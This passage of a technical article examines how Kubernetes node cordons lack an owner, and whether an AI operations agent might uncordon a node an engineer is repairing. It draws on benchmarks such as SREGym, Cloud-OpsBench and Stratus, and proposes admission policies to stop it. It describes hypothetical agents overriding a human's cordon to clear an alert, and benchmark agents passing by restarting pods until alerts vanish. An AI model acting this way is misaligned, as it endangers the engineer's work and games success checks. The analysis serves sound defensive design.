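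That would have prevented the uncordon in the earlier story, but it also stops the agent from cordoning a failing node. Suppose the disk in node-3 starts returning errors at three in the morning. Cordoning the node is probably the safest thing the agent could do, since it interrupts nothing and a person can reverse it later. Without the permission, the agent has to wake someone to do it.

Factories avoid this trade-off because the lockout rule restricts removing a lock far more tightly than applying one. RBAC can't grant permission to cordon a node without also granting permission to uncordon it.

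RBAC can, however, limit a permission to objects with particular names. A role could let the agent patch node-1 to node-6 but not node-7. If Dana took node-7 off the list before each repair, the agent couldn't uncordon it but could still cordon the others, which comes fairly close to a lock. But RBAC rules only add permissions, so nobody can write a rule for "every node except node-7", and someone has to extend the list whenever the cluster gains a machine. Dana would also need permission to edit the agent's role, which is much more power than replacing a network card should require. And if Dana and Lee both want node-7 off the list, whoever finishes first will put it back and restore the agent's access while the other is still working.

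The company could also put a small program between the agent and the API server. The program would hold the permission to patch nodes and accept only requests to cordon a node. The agent could then cordon nodes but not uncordon them, even to undo its own mistake. This works only if the agent has no other way to patch nodes.

### Finer permissions under development

Kubernetes developers have discussed permissions narrower than a whole object. In one design from the mailing-list thread *subresources -> fine grained permissions?*, the API server works out which fields a write would change and checks a separate permission for each. The company could then let the agent edit a node's labels but not its cordon flag. It still couldn't allow cordoning but forbid uncordoning, because both change the same field and the permission would have to depend on the new value.

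*KEP-4601* lets Kubernetes permission checks use the label and field selectors in a request. As of version 1.31, this applied only to listing, watching and bulk deletion, so it doesn't help restrict a patch that uncordons a node.

Conditional authorisation, proposed in Kubernetes' *KEP-5681*, is more promising. The authoriser, the part of the API server that checks permissions, currently has to decide before it has access to the content of a write. Under the proposal, it could attach a condition to its approval, which the API server would check once it has the content. In one of the proposal's examples, a user may update an object only if a sensitive field stays the same. For the agent, the condition could be that a patch must not change `spec.unschedulable` from true to false.

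Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) describes a code change that adds this support to the API server, the fourth part of a series. RBAC won't gain it automatically, since the proposal says only that it might eventually help improve RBAC. A condition like this would keep the agent from uncordoning any node. The API server would also need to have a record of who cordoned node-7 to let Dana uncordon it while refusing Lee.

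### Why a true-or-false flag can't hold an owner

Dana cordons node-7 at nine o'clock for the network card, and Lee cordons it at ten to replace a fan.

| Time | Command | What kubectl sends | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Dana runs `kubectl cordon node-7` | A read, then a patch to true | True |
| 10:00 | Lee runs `kubectl cordon node-7` | A read only | True |
| 11:00 | Dana runs `kubectl uncordon node-7` | A read, then a patch to false | False |
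| 11:05 | None; Lee is still replacing the fan | Nothing | False |

When Lee runs `kubectl cordon` at ten o'clock, the flag is already true, so kubectl skips the patch and reports that the node is already cordoned. Lee reasonably takes this to mean the node is protected. An hour later, Dana uncordons the node, which removes the cordon for both of them.

The same thing can happen even if Dana's company tells the agent to clear only cordons that it placed itself. Suppose the agent notices packet loss on node-7 at eight o'clock and cordons it. Dana comes to replace the card at nine, finds the node already cordoned, drains it and starts work. When Dana boots the machine to test the new card, the packet loss is gone, so the agent clears its own cordon. The agent has followed its instructions, but Kubernetes can now schedule pods on node-7 before Dana has finished the repair.

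Each cordon needs the name of whoever placed it attached, and the API server has to check that name when someone asks to remove the cordon. Replacing the flag with a counter alone would fix the case in the table, because Dana's uncordon would lower the count from two to one. But Dana could accidentally run the command twice and remove Lee's cordon too, and the agent could keep uncordoning until the count reached zero.

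### What the indirect traces prove

Kubernetes does leave some clues about who cordoned a node.

| Trace | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| `managedFields`, a list in the object's metadata | A program using a certain name set the flag | The program supplies the name |
| Events, short status messages about objects | The node's kubelet noticed that the flag had changed | They don't name a user, and by default they expire after an hour |
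| Annotations, free-text notes on the object | Someone with write access typed this text | Anyone who can patch the node can change or delete it |
| The API server's audit log | A particular account sent this request at this time | It is off until someone configures it |

The `managedFields` list records which program last set each field, so it doesn't reliably show who cordoned a node. kubectl's patch for a cordon includes no program name, so the API server takes one, normally just "kubectl", from the software's identification string. Dana, Lee and an agent that uses kubectl all get the same entry. The entry also disappears when someone uncordons the node, because Kubernetes doesn't store the cordon flag when it is false.

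Events are even less useful in a repair like Dana's, because the kubelet on node-7 reports the change and isn't running while the machine is off. If the agent uncordons the node then, no event records it at the time.

An annotation such as "Dana, network card, until 14:00" is more useful because it gives a colleague or a well-behaved agent a reason to stop and ask. But it has no more authority than a handwritten sign unless the API server fills in the name from the login.

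The audit log is the only one of the four that connects a change to an authenticated account. It has to be set to include request bodies. Otherwise, it would show only that Dana patched node-7, and that patch could just as well have added a label. Because the log identifies the account rather than who is using it, an uncordon by an agent running with Dana's credentials appears under Dana's name.

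Even a complete audit log would contain no cordon by Lee, because Lee's command only read the node. If the agent cordoned node-7 first, an investigator would find one cordon and one uncordon, both by the agent, and might well conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The only sign of Dana's involvement would be the evictions from the drain.

### Three nodes that lost their cordons

The machine-config controller in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, drains nodes so that OpenShift can change their configuration. W. Trevor King's Red Hat bug report, *Machine-config controller should actively manage cordon while draining*, describes a cluster running OpenShift 4.18.16 in which the controller was failing to drain three nodes. It lists 05:44:58 UTC on 12 August 2025 as the start of the alerts for all three.

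None of the nodes had the flag set. King searched the three Node objects, including `managedFields`, for the word "unschedulable" and got no matches. The controller was evicting pods, but the scheduler was placing new ones on the same nodes faster than the controller could remove them.

Something similar happens if the agent uncordons node-7 during Dana's drain, except that `kubectl drain` could report success. The OpenShift controller kept evicting the newly scheduled pods and never finished, which at least set off an alert.

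King then looked for the original cordons in the controller's log. The controller had been running since 11 August, but the oldest line left in the log was from 15:08 on 14 August, more than two days after the alerts began. King could not say how to reproduce the problem. Red Hat's summary attributes it to an unidentified "external actor", which could have been a person, a script or another controller. The report doesn't mention an audit log, which would most likely have contained the actor's name.

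King suggested that the controller either refuse to drain an uncordoned node and report the problem, or set the flag back to true whenever something else cleared it. Red Hat chose the second option, and the controller now tries to restore the cordon if a node loses it during a drain.

A program like this would give Dana more protection than a plain cordon. It would store the decision to keep node-7 out of service, so the agent couldn't cancel that decision by patching the node. But the program only reacts after the flag has changed, and the scheduler can place pods on the node in the meantime. Red Hat's fix also covers only the drain, whereas Dana's risk is greatest afterwards, while the machine is open. The program doesn't establish who is entitled to uncordon, so if an administrator clears the flag for a good reason, such as a shortage of capacity, it will reverse that too.

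### The attempt to give maintenance its own object

Many programs besides OpenShift's cordon and drain nodes. Sweet and colleagues named thirteen projects in their 2026 KubeCon slides and noted that Kubernetes has no standard way to build such a tool. A design proposal called Declarative Node Maintenance (Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal 4212, or KEP-4212) would have replaced the separate commands with a NodeMaintenance object that all these programs could share.

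In June 2024 Ojea, in *do we really want to absorb the VM/Infra problem in Core Kubernetes?* (2024), objected to a group of proposals, including KEP-4212, that would draw Kubernetes further into managing machines. Tim Bannister replied that KEP-4212 addressed a real gap, because tools have no solid convention for marking that they are draining a node or explaining why. Filip Křepinský, defending the proposal, described an administrator who starts a drain, sees it block, stops kubectl to investigate and resumes later. Other programs cannot track the progress of such a drain.

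Tim Hockin noted that Node is one of Kubernetes' oldest object types and doubted that anyone starting over would design it the same way. A node goes through states, such as being drained, that the standard life cycle of a Kubernetes object doesn't really model. This probably explains much of why Kubernetes represents something as consequential as taking a machine out of service with one boolean.

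Křepinský (2026) closed the proposal on 16 January in *The Future of Declarative Node Maintenance*, giving three reasons. The developers couldn't settle whether maintenance should apply to a node, a set of nodes or a set of devices. They also couldn't agree on which pods to evict or in what order. Finally, existing maintenance tools differ so much that a fixed series of stages would have constrained them badly.

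Its replacement, Specialised Lifecycle Management, is meant to become a general way for different teams and programs to coordinate work on a node. The first version won't support node maintenance the way the old proposal would have.

### Five new conditions that anyone authorised can write

By May 2026 the working group behind these proposals was collecting examples of what goes wrong without coordination. Hallisey (2026) wrote in *Feedback wanted on node lifecycle use cases* that the examples so far had the same theme: one component has information about a node that another needs, and no API passes it on. Dana's repair fits that description.

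Kubernetes 1.37 took a first step in August by adding five node conditions, which are status entries on the Node object: DrainInProgress, Drained, MaintenancePlanned, MaintenanceInProgress and GracefulNodeShutdownInProgress. The agent missed the difference between a node that an administrator is working on and one that has failed unexpectedly. Kubernetes' *KEP-5683*, the design document, says MaintenanceInProgress should let automation tell the two apart. Dana could set this condition to true on node-7, with "AdminRequested" as the reason and a message about the network card.

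The condition is only informational for now. According to Kubernetes' announcement, no core component reads these conditions, and the feature's on-off switch doesn't restrict who can set them. Dana still needs a cordon to keep new pods off the node, and the agent can still remove that cordon.

The notice may be somewhat harder to remove than the cordon. Conditions are part of a node's status, and changing them requires permission to patch `nodes/status`, which RBAC treats separately from `nodes`. An agent with permission only on `nodes` could uncordon node-7 but couldn't remove Dana's notice by patching the node. KEP-5683 assumes that people who can cordon will usually have both permissions, so a company would have to separate them deliberately.

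In a planned second stage, `kubectl drain` would set DrainInProgress at the start and Drained at the end, and `kubectl uncordon` would set both to false. Users would have to enable this. After the agent's uncordon, node-7 would show a time and the reason "KubectlUncordoned". That is better than no record, but it identifies only the program, not the account that ran it.

The conditions could work against Dana. KEP-5683 suggests that an autoscaler choosing machines to remove should prefer nodes marked as under maintenance. That makes sense for a machine that is leaving the cluster, but it would make a cloud machine more likely to be deleted while an engineer is still debugging it.

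### Ownership and locking are left for later

KEP-5683 lists exclusive ownership, locking and handoff among its non-goals. The Kubernetes documentation page *Node lifecycle conditions* tells writers of these conditions to coordinate ownership outside the API. If two writers publish contradictory conditions, KEP-5683 calls for an administrator to compare timestamps, reasons, messages and audit logs, stop the competing drains and then correct the conditions.

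The developers considered a dedicated status field that could have included an owner. They decided against it because they didn't want to commit to a new part of the API before defining how ownership and coordination should work. Waiting was defensible, since the project would have to support a badly designed owner field for years. As a result, the first version, like the cordon, has no field for an owner.

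In the meantime the conditions may start to have effects. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 13, 2026* (2026) describes KEP-6249, a proposal aimed at version 1.38. Before a node shuts down gracefully, its kubelet would set GracefulNodeShutdownInProgress and DrainInProgress to true, and the DaemonSet controller would create no new pods there while both stayed true. Dana could in principle set both conditions by hand to keep new DaemonSet pods off node-7, which an ordinary cordon can't do. They might not last, because under the proposal another controller clears leftover conditions when it loses contact with the kubelet, which happens as soon as Dana switches the machine off.

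KEP-5683 leaves the long-term solution to a separate proposal, KEP-6430, which is supposed to solve coordination between writers. KEP-5683 only outlines the current thinking, which is a new API that would let users express a node's states and would make transitions between them synchronous. It doesn't specify who could release a node or how two people would hold one at the same time.

Kubernetes 1.38 is due on 16 December 2026. Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* lists the EvictionRequest API among the planned additions, but it lists no owner or lock for nodes. Before then, a company that wants node-7 to show that Dana cordoned it has to add the record itself, for instance by having the API server copy the name from Dana's login when it accepts the cordon.

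## Would an AI operations agent uncordon a node that a person is working on?

Because the cordon has no name or reason on it, an agent that finds node-7 out of service has to guess why, and it could easily guess wrong and uncordon the node. Agents already have tools for uncordoning, and at least one benchmark treats a cordoned node as a fault for the agent to find. Cloud-OpsBench and SREGym, the two benchmarks closest to this situation, describe no test in which a person is working on the node, so it is harder to say how often an agent would uncordon one during a repair.

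### What access do agents get?

Many agents reach a cluster through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools and turns each call into a request to the cluster.

Microsoft Azure's *mcp-kubernetes* (2025) server sorts its tools into read-only, read-write and admin groups. In version 0.0.2, released in May 2025, the admin group contains separate tools for cordon, uncordon, drain and taint. Starting the server with the `--readonly` option withholds both the admin and the read-write tools. Withholding only the admin tools would not protect Dana's cordon, because the read-write group includes `kubectl_patch`, which can clear the flag.

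Another server, *mcp-server-kubernetes* by the developer Flux159, has one tool that lists, cordons, drains and uncordons nodes. The caller must set `confirmDrain` to true to drain a node, but needs only the operation and the node's name to uncordon one. The extra step for draining makes sense if the main worry is losing running pods, but for Dana the uncordon is the dangerous operation. The agent can also set `confirmDrain` itself, so the parameter doesn't ensure that a person has approved the drain.

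Red Hat takes a more cautious approach in its MCP server for OpenShift, which is read-only by default. An administrator has to enable writes, and can then disable destructive operations or block particular kinds of object. Uncordoning deletes nothing, so disabling destructive operations might well not prevent it. Blocking access to nodes would, but the agent might then be unable to see that node-7 was cordoned. The server also adds an identifying string to its API calls, so someone investigating an uncordon afterwards could tell from the audit log whether the agent or a person did it.

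Read-only access would protect Dana from an agent that had no other access to the cluster. But Dana's company wants an agent that can fix things, which requires some write access.

### From a pending pod to an uncordon

Suppose Dana has just booted node-7 to test the new network card. Checkout is still at half capacity, and the agent starts work on the alert:

1. It lists checkout's pods and finds two of the four pending.
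2. It reads the scheduler's messages, which report that one node is unschedulable and the others don't have enough room.
3. It lists the nodes. Node-7 shows "Ready,SchedulingDisabled", and almost nothing is running on it.
4. It runs `kubectl uncordon node-7`. The scheduler places both pods, they start, and the alert clears.

Nothing the agent read mentioned Dana. The agent could have added a machine, which costs money, or shrunk another application, which could cause a new problem. Uncordoning takes one command and appears to harm nobody. It completes the job as the agent's instructions define it, and the job will look complete until Dana cuts the power.

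The agent would probably have investigated a good deal before changing anything. In *SREGym* (2026), three agents had to repair faults in a live Kubernetes cluster, and on average they ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. Around 87% of those commands were `kubectl get` or `kubectl logs`, and the agents mostly inspected pods, Deployments and configuration data. An agent could therefore investigate checkout thoroughly and still learn very little about node-7.

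For repairs, the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex most often restarted an application with `kubectl rollout`. Restarting checkout wouldn't help here, because the new pods wouldn't have room either. Stratus, an operations agent, most often used `kubectl patch`, which accounted for 39–41% of its changes. That command can also uncordon a node, but SREGym doesn't break the patches down by object, so they aren't evidence that Stratus uncordons nodes.

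### Ignorance, misreading and override

The agent could run that uncordon for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The agent may have no information that anyone is working on the machine. The cordon flag has the same value whether a technician is replacing a card or a script crashed last week and left the node cordoned. A notice on the node that the agent can read would largely solve this.

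The agent may also notice the cordon and assume it is the fault, as a scheduling restriction sometimes is. In another exercise from iximiuz Labs, a cancelled project has left the taint `dedicated=batch:NoSchedule` on every worker node. Existing pods keep running, so nothing seems wrong until someone creates a new pod and it can't be scheduled. The solution is to remove the taints. If the project had gone ahead, the taints could have stayed and the pods could have been given a toleration. The taint looks the same in both cases, and the cluster doesn't record whether the project was cancelled. An agent looking at Dana's cordon likewise can't tell from the cluster whether it is still needed.

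Finally, the agent may know about the repair and uncordon the node anyway. It could read a note from Dana, weigh the network card repair against a shop's lost orders, and decide that the orders matter more. A human incident manager might make the same choice, but would probably phone Dana first. A better notice won't prevent this, because the agent already knows about the repair, so Dana would need a control that blocks the command.

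### Benchmarks that count a cordon as a fault

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find the cause of a failure in a cluster. It contains 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, including "Node Cordon Mismatch" and "Taint Toleration Mismatch". The researchers created each fault in a real four-node cluster, checked that it had the intended effect, and saved the responses of twelve diagnostic tools. The model queries those saved responses, then names the faulty component and the type of fault.

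The check matters because Kubernetes can hide this kind of fault. Wang and colleagues point out that tainting one node may have no visible effect if the scheduler can put the pod on another. A valid cordon case therefore needs a cordoned node and pods that can't go anywhere else, as in Dana's cluster.

In such a case the benchmark's correct answer is that the cordon caused the failure. That is a fair diagnosis, since the cordon is keeping the pods off the node. But the model has to choose from a fixed list of components and faults, so it can't answer that someone is using the machine. The model also can't change the saved cluster, so the benchmark rewards the diagnosis that would lead to an uncordon, but never the uncordon itself.

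Models can be good at diagnosing scheduling faults, which Wang and colleagues rate as easy, along with failures at start-up and at runtime. On the easy cases in a small online shop, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both named the right component and fault 92% of the time. Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the eleven models, did so 21% of the time. These figures cover the whole easy group, so the rate for cordons alone could be higher or lower.

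The models also tended to stop investigating early. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the supporting evidence in 33.1% of the online shop cases. Wang and colleagues audited 100 such runs from three models and found that in 73% of them the model had stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing it to its source. A model like this might read "unschedulable" and blame the cordon without checking why the node was cordoned.

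In SREGym, the agent also has to carry out the repair, and it can run any kubectl command. Clark, Su and colleagues list 90 problems by name in *SREGym*. None of the names refers to a cordon, but one is "taint no toleration social network", where "social network" is a sample social media application. This problem ranks near the top for how often agents both diagnosed and fixed it. SREGym's general rule is that a repair succeeds if the injected fault is gone and the system is healthy again, so an agent that removed the taint should pass.

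*SREGym* reports that repairs by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 succeeded between 40.4% and 78.5% of the time across all the problems. Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't show that they were more careful about other people's work.

Three of SREGym's other findings bear on Dana's repair:

- **Agents often fix things they don't understand.** When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still succeeded 22–62% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix. Others kept trying until something worked.
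- **They tend to settle on the first plausible anomaly.** In one problem, the frontend of a shop was missing a setting. Stratus noticed that a different service had a low memory limit and blamed that, while Claude Code blamed the tracing system. Neither inspected the frontend in any run. An empty node with scheduling disabled is a very plausible anomaly.
- **They seldom think of hardware.** In another problem, a faulty disk returned read errors. In nine runs without added noise, no agent's diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1, and the agents mostly blamed the software. An agent that doesn't consider broken hardware may not consider that someone is replacing it.

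### When a cleared alert counts as success

AIOpsLab and ITBench are older benchmarks that also let agents repair a live system, and SREGym took 34 of its problems from them. ITBench counted a cleared alert as a repair, so in 8 of its 18 repair problems an agent could pass by restarting pods until the alert went away. The program injecting the fault lost track of each pod after the restart, so the symptom disappeared although nobody had fixed the defect.

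SREGym addresses this by testing the state of the live system instead of its alerts. That is a better measure of a repair, but it wouldn't protect Dana. After the agent uncordons node-7, all four checkout pods are running and customers' requests succeed, so the application has recovered. To catch the mistake, a benchmark would have to include someone's claim on the node and fail any repair that violated it.

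One version of SREGym may have come close to testing this. In a shorter demonstration paper, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) list scheduled maintenance among the harmless background events that an agent should learn to ignore. They don't say whether this maintenance cordons a node, and the longer paper doesn't include maintenance in its list of background events. Adding a cordoned node with a note from an engineer would be a fairly small extension. The test could then compare cordons with and without a note, which would help show whether an agent uncordons a node because it doesn't know about the work or because it deliberately overrides the engineer.

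### Stratus assumes that nobody else is making changes

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an operations agent designed to be safe. The system splits its work among four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, both with read-only access. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work.

The safety rule requires that a repair never leave the system worse off than before. Chen and colleagues measure how bad things are with a severity score:

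severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × service-level violations + w₃ × unhealthy nodes

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, Stratus records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score has gone up, it undoes the repair. Otherwise, it keeps the repair.

Dana's cluster shows what the score leaves out. With all three weights set to 1, it would change like this:

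| Event | Alerts | Violations | Unhealthy nodes | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana boots node-7 for a test, with the cordon in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent uncordons node-7 and both pods start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dana cuts the power to reseat the card | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The uncordon lowers severity from 2 to 0, so Stratus keeps it. It also passes the three checks Stratus uses to decide when to stop work: the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. When Dana cuts the power, severity rises above its original level, but the repair is already complete, so Stratus would treat this as a new failure.

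If node-7 is switched off when the agent uncordons it, severity doesn't change. The formal rule only forbids an increase in severity, so it allows the repair to stand. In practice, Stratus rolls back an unsuccessful repair before trying another, which would put the cordon back.

Stratus also refuses actions that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. An uncordon passes this filter because cordoning the node again reverses it. But cordoning the node again doesn't remove the pods that arrived in the meantime or recover the customer requests that failed when Dana cut the power.

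The safety argument depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that only one agent changes the system at a time, which they enforce with a lock inside Stratus. They acknowledge that the design can't handle other agents making changes at the same time. The lock doesn't cover Dana's laptop either, so Dana can break the assumption by running kubectl during a Stratus repair. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for a test cluster, but less so for a company where engineers and agents share the work.

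The agent could even remove Dana's cordon by accident. Stratus keeps a stack of its actions, with the earlier state of each object, and undoes them in reverse order. Suppose the agent changes a label on node-7 at 8:55, when the node isn't cordoned. Dana cordons it at 9:00. At 9:05 the agent abandons its repair and restores the earlier state. If the undo writes back the whole Node object without checking for newer changes, it removes Dana's cordon, although the agent never decided to uncordon the node. An undo that restored only the label would avoid this.

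Undo is still useful. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 69.2% of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, compared with 23.1% when it could retry but not undo, and 15.4% when it had only one attempt. It could retry up to nine times, and it retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems. Retrying helps the company, but it also means that an agent that doesn't uncordon node-7 on its first attempt could do so on a later one.

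### Would a clear notice be enough?

A company could reasonably object that Dana doesn't need a lock. Dana could write "replacing network card, do not uncordon, call Dana" on the node, and the company could tell the agent to respect such notices. This would deal with ignorance and most misreading with almost no effort, and it would help Lee too. Since agents read so much before they act, they have a good chance of seeing a well-placed notice.

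An agent may miss an annotation, because it appears in the output of `kubectl describe node` but not in the ordinary list of nodes. In SREGym, `describe` made up only 9–14% of the read commands from Stratus and Claude Code, and it wasn't among Codex's three most common. A custom taint that names Dana may work better, because it stays on the node after an uncordon and appears in the scheduler's next message, which gives the agent a second chance to notice that someone is working there.

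Even if an agent reads a notice, it may not change its decision. In one SREGym problem, a database had the wrong password and a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the network connection worked and the database login failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times and still settled on memory. The example shows that an agent can see the crucial fact and dismiss it, but it is only weak evidence of how an agent would treat a direct request from Dana, because the agents misdiagnosed a fault rather than disobeyed an instruction.

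Notices also go out of date. If Dana wrote "until 14:00" and it is now 15:30, the agent has to decide whether the repair has overrun or Dana has forgotten to uncordon the node. Leaving the node cordoned is safer for Dana, but if Dana has forgotten, checkout may lose half its capacity for the night.

The company could handle this better by letting the agent cordon nodes freely and requiring approval only to uncordon them. But the approver has to be someone who knows about Dana's repair. An on-call engineer may know no more about it than the agent does, and will probably approve a request to restore an idle, healthy node during an outage.

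The requirement to ask also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't skip it. If it exists only in the agent's instructions, Dana still has only a tag, a warning that the agent can ignore. That may be enough for a small team if an occasional unexpected pod wouldn't ruin its repairs. If a pod could ruin the repair or take down something important, the API server should reject the uncordon until Dana agrees to it.

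## What rule would reserve the uncordon for the person who cordoned?

RBAC can't distinguish an uncordon from a cordon because it doesn't inspect the content of a write. The API server can inspect that content during admission control, which runs after a write is authorised and before it is stored. An administrator can add a rule there that records Dana's name when Dana cordons node-7 and refuses an uncordon from any other account.

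Admission control can treat cordon and uncordon differently. In *How can I uncordon a node in an automatic cluster?*, a forum post, a newcomer to Google's managed Kubernetes service cordons a node in an Autopilot cluster and then tries to undo it, but an admission check called GKE Warden refuses the uncordon. Dana needs a less strict rule, because this one blocks even the person who cordoned the node.

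### The order of a write

When Dana runs `kubectl cordon node-7`, the patch goes through five steps:

1. **Authentication.** The API server works out who is calling and attaches a username to the request, such as `dana@example.com`.
2. **Authorisation.** RBAC checks whether that user may patch nodes.
3. **Mutating admission.** Checks at this step can change the object. Kubernetes' built-in ones run first, then any mutating policies that the administrator has written, then webhooks, which are outside programs that the API server calls.
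4. **Validating admission.** Checks at this step can accept or refuse the object but can't change it.
5. **Storage.** The API server saves the result.

A refusal at any step ends the request, so admission control can block requests that RBAC allows but can't allow requests that RBAC denies. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it also can't block reads, which skip both admission steps.

By the time a request reaches admission, the API server has applied the patch to a copy of the stored object, so a policy can compare the whole node before and after the change. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Admission (v1)* lists what else a check receives. Suppose the agent runs under a service account called `ops` in a namespace, or section of the cluster, called `ai-agents`. These are the main inputs when it tries to uncordon node-7:

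| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| `operation` | UPDATE |
| `userInfo` | The username `system:serviceaccount:ai-agents:ops`, and the account's groups |
| `oldObject` | node-7 as stored, with the flag set to true |
| `object` | node-7 as it would be after the patch, with no flag |
| `subResource` | Empty here, but "status" for a write to the node's status |
| `dryRun` | False, unless the caller only wants to test the request |

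The operation is UPDATE whether the agent patches the node or replaces the whole object, so one admission rule covers both.

The username comes from the login, so the agent can't choose it by typing "Dana" into a field. But the API server can only tell people apart if they log in under different usernames. Kubernetes' *Authenticating* gives `kube-admin` and `jane@example.com` as common usernames. If Dana and Lee both log in as `kube-admin`, each can release the other's cordon. An agent that borrows Dana's credentials can also release Dana's cordon.

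### The rule in three parts

The rule keeps the owner's name in an annotation on the Node object, here called `example.com/cordoned-by`. A label would be easier to search for, but label values can't contain the "@" or the colons that appear in these usernames.

- **When the flag changes from false to true,** the API server writes the requester's username into the annotation, replacing anything already there.
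- **When the flag changes from true to false,** it accepts the write only if the requester's username matches the annotation in the old object.
- **While the flag stays true,** it refuses any change to the annotation by anyone other than the owner.

`kubectl drain` begins with a cordon, so it gets Dana's name onto the node too.

The second part has to read the name from the old object because the agent controls what is in the new one. If the rule compared the requester with the annotation in the new object, the agent could send a single patch that clears the flag and replaces Dana's name with its own. The names would then match, and the API server would accept the uncordon. The old object comes from storage, so the agent's patch cannot alter it.

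The agent could still replace the name and then uncordon the node as its apparent owner. The third part of the rule prevents this by blocking the agent from replacing the name.

*Record Creation Details*, a ready-made policy for the third-party policy engine Kyverno, has much the same structure. It writes the requester's identity into an annotation when someone creates an object, then refuses any later write that changes the annotation. The annotation can be permanent because an object is created only once. People cordon the same node many times, so the cordon rule has to release the name each time the node is uncordoned.

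### A missing flag has to count as false

Kubernetes doesn't store the `unschedulable` field when its value is false, so the field is absent from a node that nobody has cordoned and from the new object in an uncordon request.

A policy that reads a missing field gets an error. Suppose an administrator writes the obvious test for an uncordon, `object.spec.unschedulable == false`. When the agent uncordons node-7, the field is gone, so the expression fails with an error. If the policy's `failurePolicy` is `Ignore`, the API server skips the failed check and allows the uncordon. If it is `Fail`, the API server refuses the uncordon, but it would also refuse Dana's and nearly every other write that the policy covers on a healthy node. If those writes include status updates, kubelets across the cluster could no longer report their nodes' condition.

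An expression can avoid the error by checking `has(object.spec.unschedulable)` before reading the field. Since Kubernetes 1.29, it can instead use optional fields, as in `object.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)`, which returns the flag's value, or false if the field is missing.

### The policies

Kubernetes has two built-in kinds of admission policy, both written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions like the one above. The API server evaluates them itself, so there is no outside program to install or run. The policies below are examples that follow the documented syntax, and an administrator should try them on a test cluster before relying on them.

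The first one writes the name:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: MutatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: record-cordon-owner.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  reinvocationPolicy: IfNeeded
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["nodes"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: was-schedulable
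    expression: "!oldObject.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  - name: becomes-unschedulable
    expression: "object.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  mutations:
  - patchType: ApplyConfiguration
    applyConfiguration:
      expression: >-
        Object{metadata: Object.metadata{annotations:
        {"example.com/cordoned-by": request.userInfo.username}}}
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
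kind: MutatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: record-cordon-owner.example.com
spec:
  policyName: record-cordon-owner.example.com
```

The two match conditions limit the policy to writes that cordon a schedulable node. The mutation then merges one annotation into the Node object without changing the others. The short object at the end is a binding, and the policy has no effect without it.

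This policy never removes the name, so node-7 still carries Dana's after the repair. The leftover name doesn't affect the rule, because the next cordon overwrites it, but it could mislead someone who reads it. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-3962* (2023), the design document for these policies, the merge used here can only add and replace values. Removing the name would therefore take a second mutation in another format, JSON Patch.

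On its own, the mutation isn't a lock. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies*, an official tutorial, warns about a similar example that it only sets a default, which anyone with permission to update the object can remove. The second policy does the enforcing:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: reserve-uncordon.example.com
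spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["nodes", "nodes/status"]
  variables:
  - name: wasCordoned
    expression: "oldObject.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  - name: isCordoned
    expression: "object.spec.?unschedulable.orValue(false)"
  - name: oldOwner
    expression: "oldObject.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/cordoned-by'].orValue('')"
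  - name: newOwner
    expression: "object.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/cordoned-by'].orValue('')"
  - name: caller
    expression: "request.userInfo.username"
  validations:
  # 1. A new cordon carries the name of the account that placed it.
  - expression: >-
      variables.wasCordoned || !variables.isCordoned ||
      variables.newOwner == variables.caller
    message: "a cordon must carry the name of the account that placed it"
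    reason: Forbidden
  # 2. Only the owner may uncordon.
  - expression: >-
      !variables.wasCordoned || variables.isCordoned ||
      variables.oldOwner == '' || variables.oldOwner == variables.caller
    messageExpression: >-
      'cordoned by ' + variables.oldOwner + '; only that account may uncordon'
    reason: Forbidden
  # 3. Only the owner may change the name while the cordon is in place.
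  - expression: >-
      !variables.wasCordoned || !variables.isCordoned ||
      variables.newOwner == variables.oldOwner ||
      variables.oldOwner == variables.caller
    message: "only the owner may change the name on a cordoned node"
    reason: Forbidden
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: reserve-uncordon.example.com
spec:
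  policyName: reserve-uncordon.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

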